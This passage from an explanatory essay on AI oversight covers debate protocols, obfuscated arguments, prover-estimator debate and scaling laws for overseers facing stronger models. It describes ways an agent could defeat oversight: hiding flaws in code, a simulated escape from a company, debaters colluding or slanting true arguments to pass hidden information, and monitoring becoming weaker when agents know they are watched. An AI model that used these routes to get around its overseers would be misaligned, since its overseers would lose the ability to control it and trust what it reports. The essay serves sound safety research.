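| Car 1, car 2 | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 5 |
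| Motorway, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Beach, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| Beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so two capable cars both take it and the passengers get 5 in total. If car 1 blundered onto the beach road, the passengers would get 10, the most they can get. Say that car 2 takes the motorway and car 1 has capability $c$, so that it takes the motorway with probability $c$. The passengers' total is then

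$$10-5c.$$

If car 1 wanted what its passenger wants, it would take the beach road with probability $c$, and the passengers' total would be $5+5c$. Raising $c$ from 0 to 1 would then increase the total by 5, whereas it reduces the total by 5 when car 1 wants something different from its passenger.

Sourbut and colleagues score Car 1's alignment at one third, so it is only partly misaligned. More capability hurts a principal when the agent ranks the options open to it in the opposite order from the principal. An agent can do this in a particular case even if it agrees with its principal about most things.

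They also prove a limit on how much the principals can lose. When the agents weigh one another's interests in the same proportions as the principals would, the average loss is at most

$$\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i(1-IA_i) + r\big[(w_0-w_\epsilon)+(1-CC)(w_\star-w_0)\big].$$

The first part depends on each agent's alignment $IA_i$, weighted by the strength $\hat m_i$ of its principal's preferences, where $n$ is the number of principals and $K$ is a constant. The second part is what the agents lose by their own standards, which $r$ converts into the principals' units. They may make individual mistakes, which lower the welfare of their worst equilibrium from $w_0$ to $w_\epsilon$. They may also fail to cooperate and miss the best possible welfare $w_\star$. Their collective capability $CC$ is 1 if they cooperate as well as their individual abilities allow. Perfect capability removes the second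 part but does not change the first. Since the formula gives only an upper bound, the actual loss can rise with capability while staying below that bound, as it does with the cars.

In randomly generated games where the other scores were 0.9, the principals' welfare rose with the agents' capability, though less steeply than with their alignment. So a more capable agent with nearly the right aims is usually an improvement, but this may not continue indefinitely. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which training a model harder on an imperfect measure of quality first improved its true quality and then reduced it. A designer who saw only the initial improvement would conclude that the measure was good enough.

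### Debate before a weaker judge

Overseers who are less capable than the agents they check might compensate by setting two of those agents against each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the more true and useful information. Only one system can win, so they have no reason to help each other.

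In one example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known none of this, but only has to settle the last point in dispute.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater that cares only about winning does best to be honest, because an equally able opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in only some settings.

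It does hold for some mathematical questions. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below a million, and the judge can test a single number but not a million of them. Alice states the total for the whole range and the total for its lower half. If she is lying about the whole, she must be lying about at least one half, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and they repeat the process. After about 20 divisions they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. Against a perfect opponent, Alice can win only by giving the right total at the start.

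Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. A judge limited to quick computations can check on its own any answer that comes with a short proof. The same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, if it watches a debate between perfect players. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose the pixels.

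The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistake on the last small step. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists further conditions for using debate in practice: both systems have a proper incentive to debate, their abilities are equal, and one of them is truthful. So the debaters can be far more capable than the judge, but not than each other. Two debaters that would both gain from deceiving the judge might also collude, like the agents that score each other.

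Early tests with people were discouraging. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which one or two rounds of debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on questions about a text. Later studies, including some in which language models both debated and judged, have had more positive results.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

A lie can be hard to refute even when both debaters know it is a lie. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number has factors, but no published method finds them quickly when the number is large enough. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each is empty. Bob knows that she is lying, but to win he has to pick a range that contains a factor, and he can only guess.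 This "obfuscated arguments" problem arose unplanned in debates between people in 2020.

One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a human to check. But this gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the human has to check only a small part of a long argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the roles instead. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates the probability that each is true rather than having to find the false one. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. Her reward is larger the further off the estimate is. In the example, Bob can give each range a 90 per cent chance of being empty. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so the range she picks is probably empty, and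 Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she repeats the trick in the next round, he is off by about one percentage point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a small average reward even if he cannot solve the problems she sets him. But he can also cast doubt on a sound argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many true claims. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, which means that if each supporting claim has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is a fairly small number. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it is stable with $\rho=4$. In a proof with ten essential steps, $\rho$ is 10, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can add up to a 10 per cent chance that the proof fails.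 The procedure rejects a true claim if Alice cannot find a stable argument for it.

The original 2025 version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three later co-authors found and corrected. The corrected result still demands a lot. Over $d$ rounds, an honest Alice is sure of an expected reward of only

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}.$$

With $\rho=4$ and three rounds, that is 1/256. Bob has to keep a dishonest Alice's extra winnings well below this, and halving them takes about four times as much computing. Each additional claim per round multiplies his work by more than eight. He also has to be able to run copies of Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, meaning that it doesn't grow explosively as the questions get longer. That is a real advance, but the amount of computing he needs could still be very large.

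Even a debate that always reaches the right verdict can serve a debater's hidden aim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that there are usually many ways to win, and a debater can choose the one that suits its aim. An agent might correctly argue that the hospital should buy a certain supplier's gloves, but pick true reasons that also give the buyer a poor opinion of a rival's syringes. In their mathematical model, a debater slants its estimates slightly to convey information unrelated to the question. The slant is too small to affect its chance of winning, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues add a check for slants that persist from round to round. This check reduces the opportunity to convey such information but doesn't eliminate it, and it gives the judge more work.

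### Oversight measured against the capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well real overseers do against more capable opponents, which the theorems don't show. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from thwarting oversight. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for each one it loses.

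In Mafia, a party game, villagers try to identify a killer hidden among them. In the debate game, the overseer is the judge. In the code game, the overseer looks for deliberately hidden flaws in a program. In the last game, a role-play, an AI system tries to escape from a company while a second model monitors it and a third narrates. The table gives the overseer's estimated chance of success when the system it oversees is 400 points stronger.

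| Game | Overseer succeeds | Side that gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% | Overseen |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% | Overseer |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In all four games, the rates fall further when the system is even stronger.

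These estimates already allow for oversight in steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so more steps do not always help. Suppose a point of general ability is worth a point of skill at the game to either side. If the game favours neither side, an overseer facing a 400-point gap succeeds 9 per cent of the time in one step, but only 6 per cent of the time in two steps of 200 points each. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, the success rate is 50 per cent with one step and 58 per cent with two. Gradual oversight therefore works best where the overseer already has an advantage.

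Engels and colleagues obtained the rates by extending curves fitted to their results, and they used models available by early 2025 that were simply told to deceive. Role-playing an escape is also very different from escaping. In the code game, stronger models won more often because more of their flawed programs worked as intended, not because they hid the flaws better. The rates are therefore a poor guide to the risk from any current system, but they show that the effect of a given gap depends heavily on the task.

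Even a high success rate may not be enough if oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of failing and any failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure drops below half after 69 attempts.

### Evidence on monitoring from 2026

Studies from 2026 have found weaknesses in the monitoring of AI agents. Großmann cites research by Kale and colleagues in which monitoring became less reliable when the agents knew about it. A company that measured its detection rate on unsuspecting agents would therefore overestimate how often it catches agents that know it is watching. Rein and Kaufman audited monitoring systems already in use and found gaps in coverage and ways to evade them.

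Testing before release has a similar problem, since a good score may partly reflect what a model knows about testing. Deckenbach and colleagues further trained models on texts that describe evaluation procedures, and the models then refused harmful requests more often in safety tests. More capable models are likely to know more about both monitors and tests, so these errors may grow as the capability gap widens.

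### Where checking stays easier than doing

The usual reply to this is that overseers will have AI too. An auditor with capable software could read every invoice instead of one in 25. If misconduct brings a gain of 4 and the penalty is 10, the chance of detection has to exceed 40 per cent to deter it. If auditors recognize 80 per cent of the misconduct they look at, checking all transactions instead of a quarter of them raises detection from 20 per cent to 80 per cent. In three of the four games Engels and colleagues studied, overseers also gained more from extra ability than their opponents did.

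But AI helps auditors examine everything more than it helps them recognize offences designed to escape notice. If auditors recognize only 30 per cent of the misconduct they see, checking every transaction still leaves detection below 40 per cent. Somebody also has to check an AI auditor, which may collude with the system it audits or share its errors, as copies of the same model do. The weak, biased monitor secured the best outcome in theory only because it measured the other agent's bias perfectly.

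The other half of the reply is that checking can be easier than doing. An amateur who could never find a grandmaster's moves in the board game Go can still count the score at the end and see who won. Anyone can confirm that two numbers are factors of a third by multiplying them, however hard the factors were to find. Both cases have a short, decisive test that the more capable party cannot influence.

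A long piece of work can also be easy to check if no small part of it decides the result. In general, a strong system cannot prove to a weak checker that it has correctly done a computation that relies on many outside judgements, such as a human's opinion of each clause of a contract. If the result depends on every judgement, the checker has to examine them all. But Chen, Kalai and Xi prove that a weak checker can manage without a second debater if the result would survive a small share of wrong answers. Suppose a false result would require at least 5 per cent of the answers to be wrong. A random sample of 60 would then include at least one wrong answer 95 per cent of the time, whether there were a thousand answers or a million. The full procedure also has to make the system commit to its answers before it learns which ones the checker has chosen, so that it cannot change them.

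The advantage disappears when checkers must show that a flaw is absent. One failed test proves that a program is faulty, but a program that passes a thousand tests may still be unsafe. Großmann collects results showing that no general method can verify every interesting property of every program, and that even simple properties of some neural networks can take impractically long to verify. These results describe the worst case, and he accepts that people can still verify narrow properties of restricted systems, such as whether an agent takes only approved actions.

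An owner can therefore keep some of the advantage by choosing which tasks to give the agent. The hospital could ask a more capable agent for a purchasing program that comes with a proof that it never exceeds the budget, and use a small, well-understood program to check the proof. A ten-year plan for its wards can't be proved wise in the same way, so the hospital would have to judge it by its results, and by then the agent would have been making the hospital's decisions for a decade.
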